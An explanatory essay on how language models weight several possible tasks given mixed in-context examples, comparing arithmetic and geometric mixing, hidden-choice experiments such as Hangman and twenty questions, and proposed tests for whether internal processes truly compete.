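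The second block approximates the logarithm with a series of straight segments. If every approximate logarithm is within 0.01 of the true value, the softmax recovers each probability to within about 2% of its value. The proof also constructs its own unembedding matrix, so it doesn't show that an existing model's matrix would work.

Real models don't meet all these conditions. Even the small transformers that Yan and colleagues trained use layer normalisation. Their 128 dimensions are enough to give independent vectors to the three tasks and, in the dice and Markov experiments, the six tokens. But a language model with 4,096 dimensions can't have independent vectors for all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

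The theorem also assumes that the next token depends only on the task and the current token. In "Italy ->", the current token is the arrow, which is the same for every country. A network therefore also needs information about the query, "Italy". The theorem shows that a weighted task state is compatible with an arithmetic mixture at the output, but a language model would need some other way to produce that mixture.

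The steering experiment on small models provides some evidence that training can lead to such a solution, because steering moved the outputs towards the arithmetic mixture for the chosen weights. But Yan and colleagues report no comparison with the geometric mixture, and the two can be very similar for dice. Suppose one die lands on 6 half the time, another lands on 1 half the time, and every other face of each die has a probability of 0.1. The KL divergence between the equally weighted arithmetic and geometric mixtures is then only about 0.01, less than the mismatch of 0.03 that remained after steering. The divergence is about 0.08 for the Rome example, so tasks with nearly certain but different answers would make a better test.

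### A possible source of the irrelevant output

Partly geometric mixing could explain the extra irrelevant output in Llama-3 8B. This is a hypothesis, and Xiong and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. The layers after the insertion point may not fully turn averaged task vectors into averaged probabilities. Any continuation that both tasks give some probability would then gain from the averaging. For example, the vectors for translating a number into German and into Italian might both leave some probability on repeating the number in digits.

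Geometric mixing would also explain why the two answers' probabilities responded less linearly to the proportions of the two vectors. The table shows how the Rome example changes with the weight on task A:

| Weight on task A | Arithmetic: Rome / Italian / Italy | Geometric: Rome / Italian / Italy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.08 | 0.39 / 0.39 / 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.73 / 0.11 / 0.17 |
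| 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.04 / 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.02 / 0.08 | 0.90 / 0.02 / 0.08 |

In the arithmetic mixture, every probability changes linearly with the task weights. In the geometric mixture, the probability of "Italian" drops quickly as its task loses weight, and the probability of "Italy" peaks in the middle. This compromise answer gains as long as its probability differs less between the two tasks than the probabilities of "Rome" and "Italian" do, even if it isn't equal under both.

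A rival explanation is that the averaged vectors are unnatural inputs for the later layers. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" in Llama 3.1 8B. The average activations for the seven days lie on a loop. When the researchers replaced the activation with points on a straight line between two days, which cuts across the loop, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In some of their tasks, which also covered months, letters and ages, near the midpoint of the line unrelated tokens together became more probable than any single answer of the correct type. When the researchers followed the loop instead, probability moved smoothly through the days in between.

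These results don't rule out geometric mixing. The replacement took place at layer 28 of 32, and with so few layers left, the output may still have been close to a geometric mixture of the two endpoints. Days of the week also have a natural order, so Tuesday is a sensible compromise between Monday and Wednesday, but there is no obvious compromise between "name the capital" and "name the language".

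An experiment could separate these explanations by recording the full next-token distribution, not just the two correct answers and a total for everything else. For each query, researchers would separately insert the vector for task A, the vector for task B and several weighted averages of the two. They could then calculate the arithmetic and geometric mixtures of the two single-task distributions at each weight and measure which is closer to the distribution the averaged vector produces. The single-task distributions already include the errors each vector causes by itself, so those errors wouldn't count as an effect of averaging.

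Under arithmetic mixing, the total probability of irrelevant tokens cannot exceed the higher of the two single-task totals. A peak above both totals at an intermediate weight would therefore rule out a purely arithmetic mixture. The mixture might still not be geometric, because an unnatural input could also cause a peak. A more specific test of geometric mixing is whether the difference between any two tokens' log-probabilities changes linearly with the weight. An unnatural input is the more likely cause if the tokens that gain probability had almost none under either task alone.

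Researchers could also repeat the insertion at later and later layers. The output should approach the geometric mixture near the end, apart from the effect of the final normalisation, and how far it differs from that mixture at earlier layers would show how much the remaining layers change the result. Finally, researchers could take the state from a real mixed prompt and insert it into the same prompt without examples. If that state produced much less irrelevant output than a straight-line average with the same proportions, the averaging itself would be the cause of the irrelevant output. If it produced just as much, the more likely cause would be that the later layers no longer have access to the examples.

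## What happens to the mixture once a token is chosen

A written answer usually takes several forward passes, and the sampler adds one token to the prompt after each. Suppose it picks "cent", the first word of the French answer, on the "91+83" prompt. The next pass starts from a prompt that ends in "91+83->cent", and only the French answer, out of the four correct ones, still fits.

Once the model chooses "cent", Bayes' rule multiplies each task's weight by the probability that the task would produce that token. The three tasks other than French almost never produce it, so after rescaling, the French task's weight rises from 0.11 to nearly 1.

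The probabilities that Xiong and colleagues measured are consistent with this. All outputs other than the four correct answers, including hybrids such as "cent seventy-four", together received only 0.02 of the probability. Even if all of that 0.02 went to outputs that start with "cent", the correct French answer would account for 0.11 of the 0.13 total for such outputs, or about 85%.

Xiong and colleagues use the term "generation collapse" for the model's tendency to predict tokens for a single task after the first token. They introduce the term when discussing limitations, give no measurements, and treat the collapse as an obstacle to getting several answers from the model. Within one answer, though, any competent model should behave this way, because mixing all four languages would produce a jumble of number words.

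The collapse can take more than one token. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a model that has written "2" in the test with six arithmetic tasks could still produce 22, 23 or 24. The second digit determines which of those three tasks the model completes.

The sampler chooses the token, not the network, so if one run prints the sum in French and another prints it in English, the difference first arises in the sampler. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that such a difference can't show that the model had already made different choices.

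Choosing a token doesn't erase the mixture. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so adding "cent" doesn't change the vector at the arrow, and later positions can still read from it. If someone deletes "cent" and samples again, the probabilities are the same as before.

### Keeping several answers going

Xiong and colleagues hope that a different decoding method could preserve several tasks throughout an answer. They point to *Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method designed for autocomplete. An application that offers three suggestions normally generates each one separately. Superposed decoding runs the model once per step for all three drafts. The model receives a weighted average of the embeddings of the drafts' latest tokens, with weights proportional to the drafts' probabilities. The method then combines each draft with the three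 most probable next tokens and keeps the best three of the nine candidates.

The pass produces only one next-token distribution, so it doesn't show which draft each token belongs to. To match tokens to drafts, Shen and colleagues use tables of how often short word sequences occur in a large body of text. They multiply the model's probability for a token by the tables' probability, each raised to a power. The product is a geometric mixture before rescaling, so a token scores well only if neither probability is too low.

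The method works only if the model's response to an averaged embedding is close to the average of its responses to the separate embeddings. In Llama-2 7B, the average cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.6 or above for ten tokens, and Shen and colleagues settled on drafts of that length. The drafts often differ by only a word or two, for example saying that the Titanic "struck" or "hit" an iceberg. Answers in different languages would be harder. After averaging "cent" and "one", the model would have to rank both "soixante" and "hundred" highly in a single distribution, and the tables would have to assign each word to the right draft.

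### From one answer to the next

Once the French answer is complete, the prompt can continue with a new query, such as "52+19->". The model could then go back to dividing its probability among four answers, since the English, Spanish and digit examples are still in the prompt, or it could stay with French. Both are compatible with the mixture collapsing to one task within a single answer.

The critic who questioned the calibration of Xiong and colleagues' models also argued that a calibrated model would not collapse across answers. Suppose a prompt has 20 examples each of tasks A and B, and every generated answer joins the prompt as a new example. A model that matches the proportions performs task A with probability

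$$P(A) = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the current numbers of examples. The first probability is 0.5. After one answer from task A, it is 21/41, or about 0.51.

Probability theorists know this process as a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Starting from 20 balls of each colour, the long-run share of one colour follows a Beta(20, 20) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

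$$\sqrt{\frac{20 \times 20}{40^2 \times 41}} \approx 0.08.$$

About 95% of long runs would end with task A's share between 35% and 65%. The chance that either task ends with more than 90% is below one in a billion. Runs that start from fewer examples vary more. With five examples of each task, about 95% of runs would end with task A's share between 21% and 79%, and with one of each, every long-run share is equally likely.

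The fresh-draw learner, which assumes the task is drawn at random again for each example, behaves almost identically. Its probabilities are those of an urn with one extra ball of each colour. The learner that assumes a single task with 1% slips would mostly stay with the task of its first answer, because one extra example nearly settles the task for it. The probability that ten successive answers all come from the same task is about 90% for this learner and about 0.5% for the urn.

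Successive answers can therefore distinguish between explanations that a single forward pass on an evenly split prompt can't. If a model stays with the task sampled first, it was uncertain about which single task applied. If it keeps roughly the starting ratio, its behaviour fits either a mixed rule or an averaging process that matches the proportions without any belief about rules.

A model with a fixed bias complicates the test. Suppose that, whatever the mix of examples, the model answers in digits more often than digit answers appear in the examples. Each round then tends to raise the share of digits, so the run drifts towards digits even if the model never infers that there is only one task. Repeated runs would reveal the bias, because they would all drift towards the same task regardless of the first draw.

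The urn argument counts against Xiong and colleagues' claim only if it covers successive answers. They describe what happens after the first token, which most naturally means the rest of the same answer. They and their critic could both be right, because a calibrated model would collapse to one task within each answer and still keep the ratio of tasks across answers.

### Task vectors that cover only the next subtask

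Some evidence suggests that models form a new task representation for each part of an answer. Li and Campbell prompted Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) with examples that each applied several different tasks in a row and separated the outputs with commas. They extracted a task vector at the colon just before the answer.

The vector supported the first subtask, but accuracy dropped sharply on the later ones. In some prompts that repeated one task on several words, the same kind of vector supported the whole answer. Li and Campbell then found vectors for the later subtasks at the commas right before those subtasks. Inserting those vectors alone didn't fully restore performance, and they suspect that the information is spread across the colon and the commas. Qwen3 models showed a similar decline over the course of an answer.

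These prompts fix the order of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't involve a mixture. But if a task vector forms only shortly before the model uses it, the task weights at one arrow may not carry over to the next. The model would form new weights from the examples and the answers already in the text, which is how the urn works. However, Li and Campbell changed one position and one layer at a time, so they could have missed a task representation spread over several positions or layers.

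### Twenty questions and the superposition of characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds apply a similar idea to whole conversations in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023; also published in *Nature*). They describe a chatbot as playing a character that it hasn't fixed in advance. At each point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model maintains a probability distribution over them, which they call a superposition. Each new piece of text narrows the distribution. Xiong and colleagues present task superposition as support for this view.

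Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. They say the chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, without ever picking an object as a person would. Each answer rules out some objects.

Shanahan and colleagues propose a simple check, in which the user asks at the end what the object was and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. They argue that this couldn't happen if the chatbot had really thought of an object at the start, but note that a chatbot could get around the problem by recording an object in a monologue that the user can't see.

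The check shows that the object was still undecided when the final reply began. It doesn't show that the network represents several objects or characters internally, and Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether it does. The game also differs from a mixed prompt because "Name an object that fits these answers" is one task with many acceptable outputs, so having several possible objects doesn't necessarily mean that several tasks are active.

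### Tests of whether models make a hidden choice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a number game. The prompt asked the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and a scripted reply confirmed that it had. They then asked whether it was one particular number, running 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1.

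For 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the total was below 0.05, as they denied nearly every number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, answering "yes" to seven in about 60% of trials. But its total was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and only 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the good result for 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence.

A total of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number, because a model that hadn't chosen one but said "yes" to each of the ten with a probability of 0.1 would get the same total. The test can rule out a hidden choice but can't distinguish one from a calibrated mixture, and totals near zero are inconsistent with both.

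Huang and colleagues also had models answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others by size, weight and similar properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of trials, which they attribute mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object. But it still did so in 72.5% of trials when the prompt named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, so most of the failures may come from mistakes in reasoning.

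Consistent answers in twenty questions don't prove that the model has secretly chosen a word. In the version in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model loses as soon as its answers contradict one another, so it could win without ever choosing a word, as long as at least one word fitted all its answers.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, avoided this problem by copying the conversation into several branches after a model had hosted four turns of Hangman. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the one the model had named. A model passed only if it confirmed that word, rejected the others, and had not revealed the secret during the game.

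They ran 50 games for each model under each condition:

| What the model kept between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Its full private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

All four models write out reasoning before they reply and could choose a word there, but ordinary chat interfaces discard that text between turns, so the choice is lost. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness. Private notes helped three of the models substantially but raised Qwen3 32B only from 12% to 18%.

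Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model with access only to the visible conversation can't keep a secret word and answer consistently. If two words both fit the conversation, the model's output probabilities are the same whichever is the secret, but some question has a different correct answer for each word. The proof assumes that the secret can differ between games with identical transcripts. A model that always chose "jazz" could answer consistently without private memory, since it would arrive at the same word every turn. The low scores in the first row show that these models rarely arrive at the same word every turn.

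In the most direct test, Shkolnikov told two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten listed options and reply only "DONE". After that reply, each model's runs all had the same text and therefore the same state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options.

When the prompt instead stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In another condition, Shkolnikov let the sampler pick an option and added it to the conversation. The model's later preference matched the sampled option in about 99% of cases, and the model also gave reasons for whichever option the sampler had drawn. Similarly, a model's explanation of why it answered in French could come from seeing the word "cent" in the text, and not reflect how that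 word got there.

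## What competing drives would require

On the competing drives account, the model prints "Rome" because the process behind it outweighs a separate one behind "Italian". To be worth testing, the account needs a stricter meaning of "drive" than any process that supports a losing token. For almost every answer, some attention heads or feed-forward blocks raise the score of a token that loses. If each of those counted as a drive, a model completing "2 + 2 =" would have competing drives whenever one head slightly raised the score of "5".

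Philosophers have long distinguished being torn between two options from being unsure which is right. In the *Republic*, Plato describes people who are thirsty but hold back from drinking. He argues that the same part of the soul can't do both, so the soul has more than one part. Bernard Williams compared conflicts between desires with conflicts between beliefs. People who discover that two of their beliefs conflict tend to give one up, but a desire they don't act on can survive as regret for what they missed. Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who wants to be free of the craving raises the question of whether a desire that moves someone to act is really their own.

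These ideas suggest four tests for a language model:

- Removal: researchers can switch off either process while the other keeps working.
- Suppression: strengthening one process weakens the other.
- Persistence: the losing process goes on affecting later behaviour.
- Ownership: the push towards an answer belongs to the model and not only to the prompt.

The tests are proposals, and each is open to an objection.

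### Removing one process

To apply the removal test, researchers would find the heads that make "Rome" more likely and replace their output with an average from unrelated prompts. The model should still be able to name languages. If they did the same to the heads that make "Italian" more likely, the model should still be able to name capitals.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified heads that would be natural candidates. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and called the head a lexical task head if, on at least a tenth of the prompts, the ten highest-scoring tokens included a word describing the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

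On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, so both kinds of prompt seem to work partly through the same heads. If the instruction asks for languages and some of the examples show capitals, the conflict may therefore not be between one process that follows instructions and another that follows examples. The overlap is not complete, though. Lexical task heads are largely distinct from the heads that produce function vectors, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions and examples relied on mostly different function-vector heads.

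Related tasks also share heads. Head 25 in layer 16 produced words like "cities" when the task was to name a capital, "companies" when it was to name a product's producer, and "countries" when it was to say where a landmark is. Switching it off could therefore impair several tasks at once.

The removal test is too easy to pass. The network that Xiong and colleagues built by hand has separate heads for each task, so deleting one task's heads would leave the other tasks working. Yet that network only averages, and no task prevails over another. The test can also give a false negative if other heads take over the work of the ones researchers switch off.

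### Why a fall in probability doesn't show suppression

Because softmax probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of "Italian" lowers the total probability of all other tokens, even if nothing acts on them directly.

The table starts from the logits used earlier for "Rome", "Italian" and "I", and adds an unrelated token, "chair", with a logit of −3. The last two columns give differences between logits.

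| Change | Logits: Rome / Italian / I / chair | Probabilities: Rome / Italian / I | Rome minus chair | I minus chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 4 / 3 / −3 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 8 | 6 |
| "Italian" rises by 2 | 5 / 6 / 3 / −3 | 0.26 / 0.71 / 0.04 | 8 | 6 |
| "Rome" falls by 1.73 | 3.27 / 4 / 3 / −3 | 0.26 / 0.54 / 0.20 | 6.27 | 6 |
| "Italian" rises by 2, then all logits shrink by a fifth | 4 / 4.8 / 2.4 / −2.4 | 0.29 / 0.65 / 0.06 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

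The probability of "Rome" falls from 0.67 to 0.26 in both the second and third rows, but only the third row involves suppression. In the second, the logit of "Rome" and its lead over the logit of "chair" are unchanged.

Since only the gaps between logits matter, researchers need to compare the logit of "Rome" with those of unrelated tokens, and should make more than one such comparison. The final normalisation can cause a large contribution towards "Italian" to shrink every other contribution. In the last row, this shrinks the gap between "I" and "chair" by the same proportion as the gap between "Rome" and "chair". A process that specifically suppresses "Rome" shrinks the gap between "Rome" and "chair" by a larger proportion than the gap between "I" and "chair".

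Lower activity in the heads behind "Rome" would be another sign of suppression, but it needs similarly careful interpretation because each attention head's weights over earlier positions also sum to one. A head that attends more to the language examples must therefore attend less to the rest of the prompt. Likewise, if a network represents tasks by weights that sum to one, as in the small transformers that Yan and colleagues steered, one task's weight must fall when another's rises.

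The best evidence would come from switching off the heads for one task, while keeping the prompt the same, and checking whether the other task's heads become more active or the logit of that task's answer rises relative to those of several unrelated tokens. If nothing changes, neither process was suppressing the other.

That result wouldn't refute the competing drives account, however, because two processes could compete by adding to different logits. Neither would weaken the other, but the output would still favour the stronger one. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because a network that calculates normalised task weights might respond to the intervention in the same way as one whose drives suppress each other.

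### Two heads that suppress copying

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of competition inside a language model, found a form of suppression. The study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

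Ortu and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the logits of the two answers. Two heads in the last two layers attended mainly to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head did. Their contributions to the true answer's logit were below their layers' averages, so they did not compensate by raising it.

The intervention results are consistent with this. When Ortu and colleagues disabled both heads, the share of true answers fell from about 4% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose to 50%. A similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

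Even so, the logits of both answers rose through the layers of GPT-2, from below 1 to around 15. The suppression isn't visible in these totals because other components raised the false answer's logit by much more than the two heads lowered it.

This is suppression of an answer, but it's doubtful that one drive is suppressing another. Ortu and colleagues note that earlier research found the same two heads suppressing copied words in GPT-2 small. The heads may lower "Google" because the model is about to repeat it, whether or not the model can recall who made the iPhone. Using an invented product, which has no true answer to recall, would test this. If the heads lowered "Google" just as much, factual recall couldn't be driving them.

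Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and found further evidence against a direct contest. After the false statement, they asked "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence. They kept only the 4,329 prompts on which GPT-2 small gave either the true or the false answer. When they strengthened the two heads, which weakened the copied answer, only 175 prompts still produced the false answer, but about 1,400 produced neither the true nor the false one.

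The finding about specialised heads also held up less well in a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia, but in Llama 3.1 8B they found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling that head had a mild effect, and so did a fivefold increase in the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer. The share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Either the work is spread over more heads in Llama, or the method fails to find the heads that matter.

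### The even number or the first number

Yang and colleagues looked for competition between tasks in prompts whose examples fit more than one. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name a product's producer, but "North Korea" could be the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country. The model answered "America" instead of the intended "Dodge".

A similar effect occurred with lists of two numbers. The clear examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4" fit the rule "choose the even number" but not "choose the first number". The ambiguous examples "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4" fit both rules. Given the same new lists, the model chose the even number 94% of the time after clear examples and 0% of the time after ambiguous ones.

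The 0% score counts only the even number as correct because the researchers had chosen the even-number task as the target. Giving the first number also fits both ambiguous examples. Accuracy doesn't show how the model divided its probability among the possible answers, so a score of 0% doesn't necessarily mean that the even-number task had no influence.

The activity of the heads is more informative. After ambiguous examples, the signals for the even-number task were weaker and those for the first-number task were stronger. The heads' task labels are somewhat uncertain, because the heads that Yang and colleagues list for the even-number task produced words like "pair", "two" and "duo", which could describe any list of two numbers. But the lists had two numbers in both conditions, so that alone can't explain the difference in signals.

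Yang and colleagues say that the competing task dilutes the signal for the intended one. Dilution is a better description than suppression, because no process has to act against another. The even-number rule fits all the examples in both conditions, so its signal presumably weakened because another rule also fitted. This should happen if the tasks' weights sum to one. Seeing "[3, 4] → 4" rules out the first-number task and leaves the even-number task with nearly all the weight, while "[4, 3] → 4" fits both tasks, so the weight is split between them.

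The product prompts are even weaker evidence. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" is a less typical example of naming a producer than the pair it replaced, "Gmail: Google", so the producer task's signal might have weakened even if the model had learned nothing about countries. The two tasks may also share some heads, as head 25 in layer 16 suggests. If a shared head switches from "companies" to "countries", the producer task loses that head without a separate process suppressing the task.

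Yang and colleagues compared activity on the ambiguous prompts without switching off the rival task's heads, and they call these analyses exploratory. The heads they list for the even-number task are in layers 13, 18 and 21, and those for the first-number task are in layers 17, 20 and 28. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so these first-number heads can't have weakened the even-number head in layer 13. A further test would be to switch off the first-number head in layer 17. If that restored activity in the even-number heads in layers 18 and 21, it would be evidence of suppression.

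Yang and colleagues showed that strengthening a task can change the output without removing all influence of the competing task. They amplified the "Python" heads while the model was completing a JavaScript program. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time. In one printed example, though, it wrote the Python code after the two slashes that mark a comment in JavaScript. When they amplified the "JavaScript" heads on a Python program, the model wrote JavaScript code after Python's comment marks. In both cases, the language of the original program evidently still affected the format.

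### A task vector inserted against the examples

Hendel and colleagues inserted a task vector that conflicted with the examples, which at first looks like a direct contest between tasks. In one pairing, which resembles the number lists, the examples were for choosing the last item of a list and the vector was for choosing the first. With the examples alone, the model gave the last item 95% of the time. After the insertion, it gave the first item 78% of the time.

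But the inserted vector overwrote whatever the examples had contributed at the final arrow up to that layer, so the inserted task didn't have to suppress anything. After that, the examples could affect the answer only through attention in later layers, which Hendel and colleagues suggest may have slightly lowered accuracy on the inserted task.

Adding a vector to the residual stream, as Todd and colleagues do, would be a fairer test because it leaves the examples' contribution in place. Researchers could gradually increase the strength of the added vector and measure the logit of the last item relative to those of unrelated tokens. If the gap stayed steady, that would mean the inserted task was only outweighing the other.

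### Effects that outlast the answer

Regret is a sign of conflict in people because it can continue after they have chosen. The closest evidence for transformers is that examples from an earlier task can interfere with a later one. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear functions, which are weighted sums of two inputs, and quadratic functions, which here are weighted sums of the two squared inputs. No training prompt switched from one kind of function to the other.

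At test time, the prompts contained up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and a quadratic query. With no linear examples and more than two quadratic ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Adding linear examples first made the error larger, and further quadratic examples reduced it by less and less. The same pattern appeared with the two tasks in the opposite order.

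How well the models recovered depended on their training. Those trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest on quadratic queries, but did much worse when the switch went the other way. Models trained on a random alternation of the two recovered least. As an exception to the general pattern, a few linear examples reduced the sequentially trained model's error when it had very few quadratic ones.

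This interference does not pass the persistence test because the linear examples stay in the prompt. A learner with no drive towards linear functions would also make errors after a switch if it fitted one function to everything it had seen. Rød and colleagues leave a comparison with standard regression methods to future work.

A stricter test would keep the text fixed and change only what the model has stored about the losing task. Suppose a model answers "Rome" after a mixed prompt and then receives a new country. Researchers could replace the stored vectors at the arrow before "Rome" with vectors from a run in which every example gave a capital. If the model then became less likely to answer with a language, the losing task's earlier activity had been affecting its later behaviour.

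If the other task stays active after the model samples "Rome", that helps to rule out that the model has settled on one task for good. It doesn't show that competing drives keep the other task active, because an unresolved mixture would also persist.

### Where the push comes from

In most experiments on mixed prompts, only the examples push the model towards any of the answers. Without them, it would be unlikely to respond to "Italy ->" with a language or a first letter. The prompts that Ortu and colleagues used come closer to passing the ownership test, because the model learned "Apple" in training and only "Google" comes from the false statement in the prompt. Without that statement, the model should still answer "Apple".

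Ortu and colleagues intended to include only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, and they filtered the prompts again before repeating the analysis.

A correct completion doesn't always come from the model's memory. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and many of the product names begin with the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model could copy "Microsoft" from the question. Strengthening the two heads made true answers outnumber false ones in only three subject categories, including vehicles and computers. In these cases the competition may be between two words in the prompt rather than between memory and copying.

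The wording also affects how strongly the prompt steers the model away from the true answer. When the sentence about the iPhone was repeated word for word, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about 5% of the time. With the question format, it did so about half the time, although the two sets of prompts were not identical.

The problem with the ownership test is that every push depends on both the model and the prompt. A model copies "Google" only because training gave it a tendency to copy. People, too, may want cake only when they see it, but the desire is still theirs. It might be more useful to measure how widely a push appears across different prompts. The bias towards digits on the evenly mixed "91+83" prompt is a candidate for a drive. But a model that had learned that digits are the most common way to write a sum would show the same bias, which would then be a prior belief about the task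 instead of a drive.

### Reaching between two targets

Researchers who study human movement have faced a similar problem. When people must start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often aim between them. One explanation is that the brain prepares a movement to each target and averages them. Another is that it prepares a single movement suited to the uncertainty, because aiming between the targets keeps both within easy reach.

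Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *Hedging Your Bets*, varied how useful it was to aim between two target positions. A target sometimes jumped to a new position just before the movement began. People often aimed between the old and new positions when these were 45° apart, but switched more abruptly from one to the other when they were 135° apart. A virtual barrier between positions 45° apart also made in-between movements rarer. Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, found in-between movements only at slower speeds, where they improved performance.

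*Motor planning under uncertainty* (Alhussein and Smith, 2021) reports an experiment in which the explanations predict opposite results. Sixteen people held a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways in one direction on reaches to a left or right target, and in the opposite direction on reaches to a central one. They learned to push back. The researchers then showed the left and right targets together and removed one only after the hand had moved 3 cm. An average of the two side movements would include the force learned for the sides, while a single plan for a central movement would include the opposite force. The forces people produced were significantly closer to the single-plan prediction. A second experiment with obstacles led to the same conclusion. *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization* (Nashed, Diamond and colleagues, 2017) also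 favours a single plan, based on how tightly people gripped an object.

A single process can therefore produce an in-between response, even when two separate processes seem the obvious explanation. The comparison with language models is loose, because a hand can follow only one path, whereas a forward pass can give probability to both "Rome" and "Italian". But training penalises a language model for giving low probability to the token that comes next. When either answer could follow, a single predictor does best by dividing its probability between them, even without a competing process.

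## Whether an unresolved mixture is a third option

A forward pass that ends with 0.67 on "Rome" and 0.24 on "Italian" has not settled on capitals, and it need not contain a struggle between capitals and languages. The argument for treating such a state as a third possibility has four premises:

- Several tasks keep weight until the end of the forward pass.
- The weights follow the evidence in the prompt.
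- Nothing within the pass selects one task.
- Competing drives require more than several weighted tasks.

If several tasks keep weight and nothing selects one, the model hasn't inferred a single task and carried it out. If competing drives require more than an unresolved mixture, the mixture isn't a conflict either. The premise about evidence explains the values of the weights, so we don't need to postulate drives to explain them.

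### Several tasks keep weight

The "91+83" prompt is not unusual. In each of the four sets of tasks that Xiong and colleagues tested, every model had a median probability well above zero for at least two tasks.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* examines the intermediate layers. The researchers gave models arithmetic examples, one of which followed the wrong operator. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the residual stream, to detect each operator. The probes found both the right and the wrong operator, most clearly in the early to middle layers.

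The researchers also multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the unembedding matrix, which shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. For this test, the prompt asked for the operator itself. Both operators had low probability until the late layers, where they rose together. When the right operator first reached 0.15, the wrong one was at 0.13. In the last layer shown, the right operator was at 0.39 and the wrong one at 0.22. With no corrupted example, the wrong operator stayed at zero.

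If these values are averages over prompts, some prompts may have ended with only one operator. There is still good evidence that several tasks can keep weight until the end of a forward pass. How often this happens outside such tests is a separate question.

### The weights follow the evidence

More and clearer evidence does strengthen a task. Yang and colleagues found that, as they added examples, more of a task's lexical task heads became active and their outputs grew. For 14 of 17 tasks, the number or strength of these heads rose with accuracy. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. The 235B model was 60% accurate when given eight examples of distinctive national sports, but only 20% accurate when the eight examples also fitted other rules.

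But the weights don't change with the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In the study of conflicting examples, one corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even when there were seven correct examples alongside the corrupted one, a ratio at which both the one-task learner and the fresh-draw learner would still favour the right rule. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers matched the corrupted operator, so the errors weren't random. The loss in accuracy also depended on the corrupted example's position in the list, although every example was equally informative.

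Biases towards particular tasks are easier to reconcile with Bayes' rule than effects of an example's position. On the addition prompts, Llama-3 70B was biased towards digits, Qwen-1.5 72B was biased towards English, and GPT-3.5 had no strong bias. Three Bayesian learners with different priors could disagree in the same way. But if a learner treats the examples as exchangeable, moving an example can't change its response.

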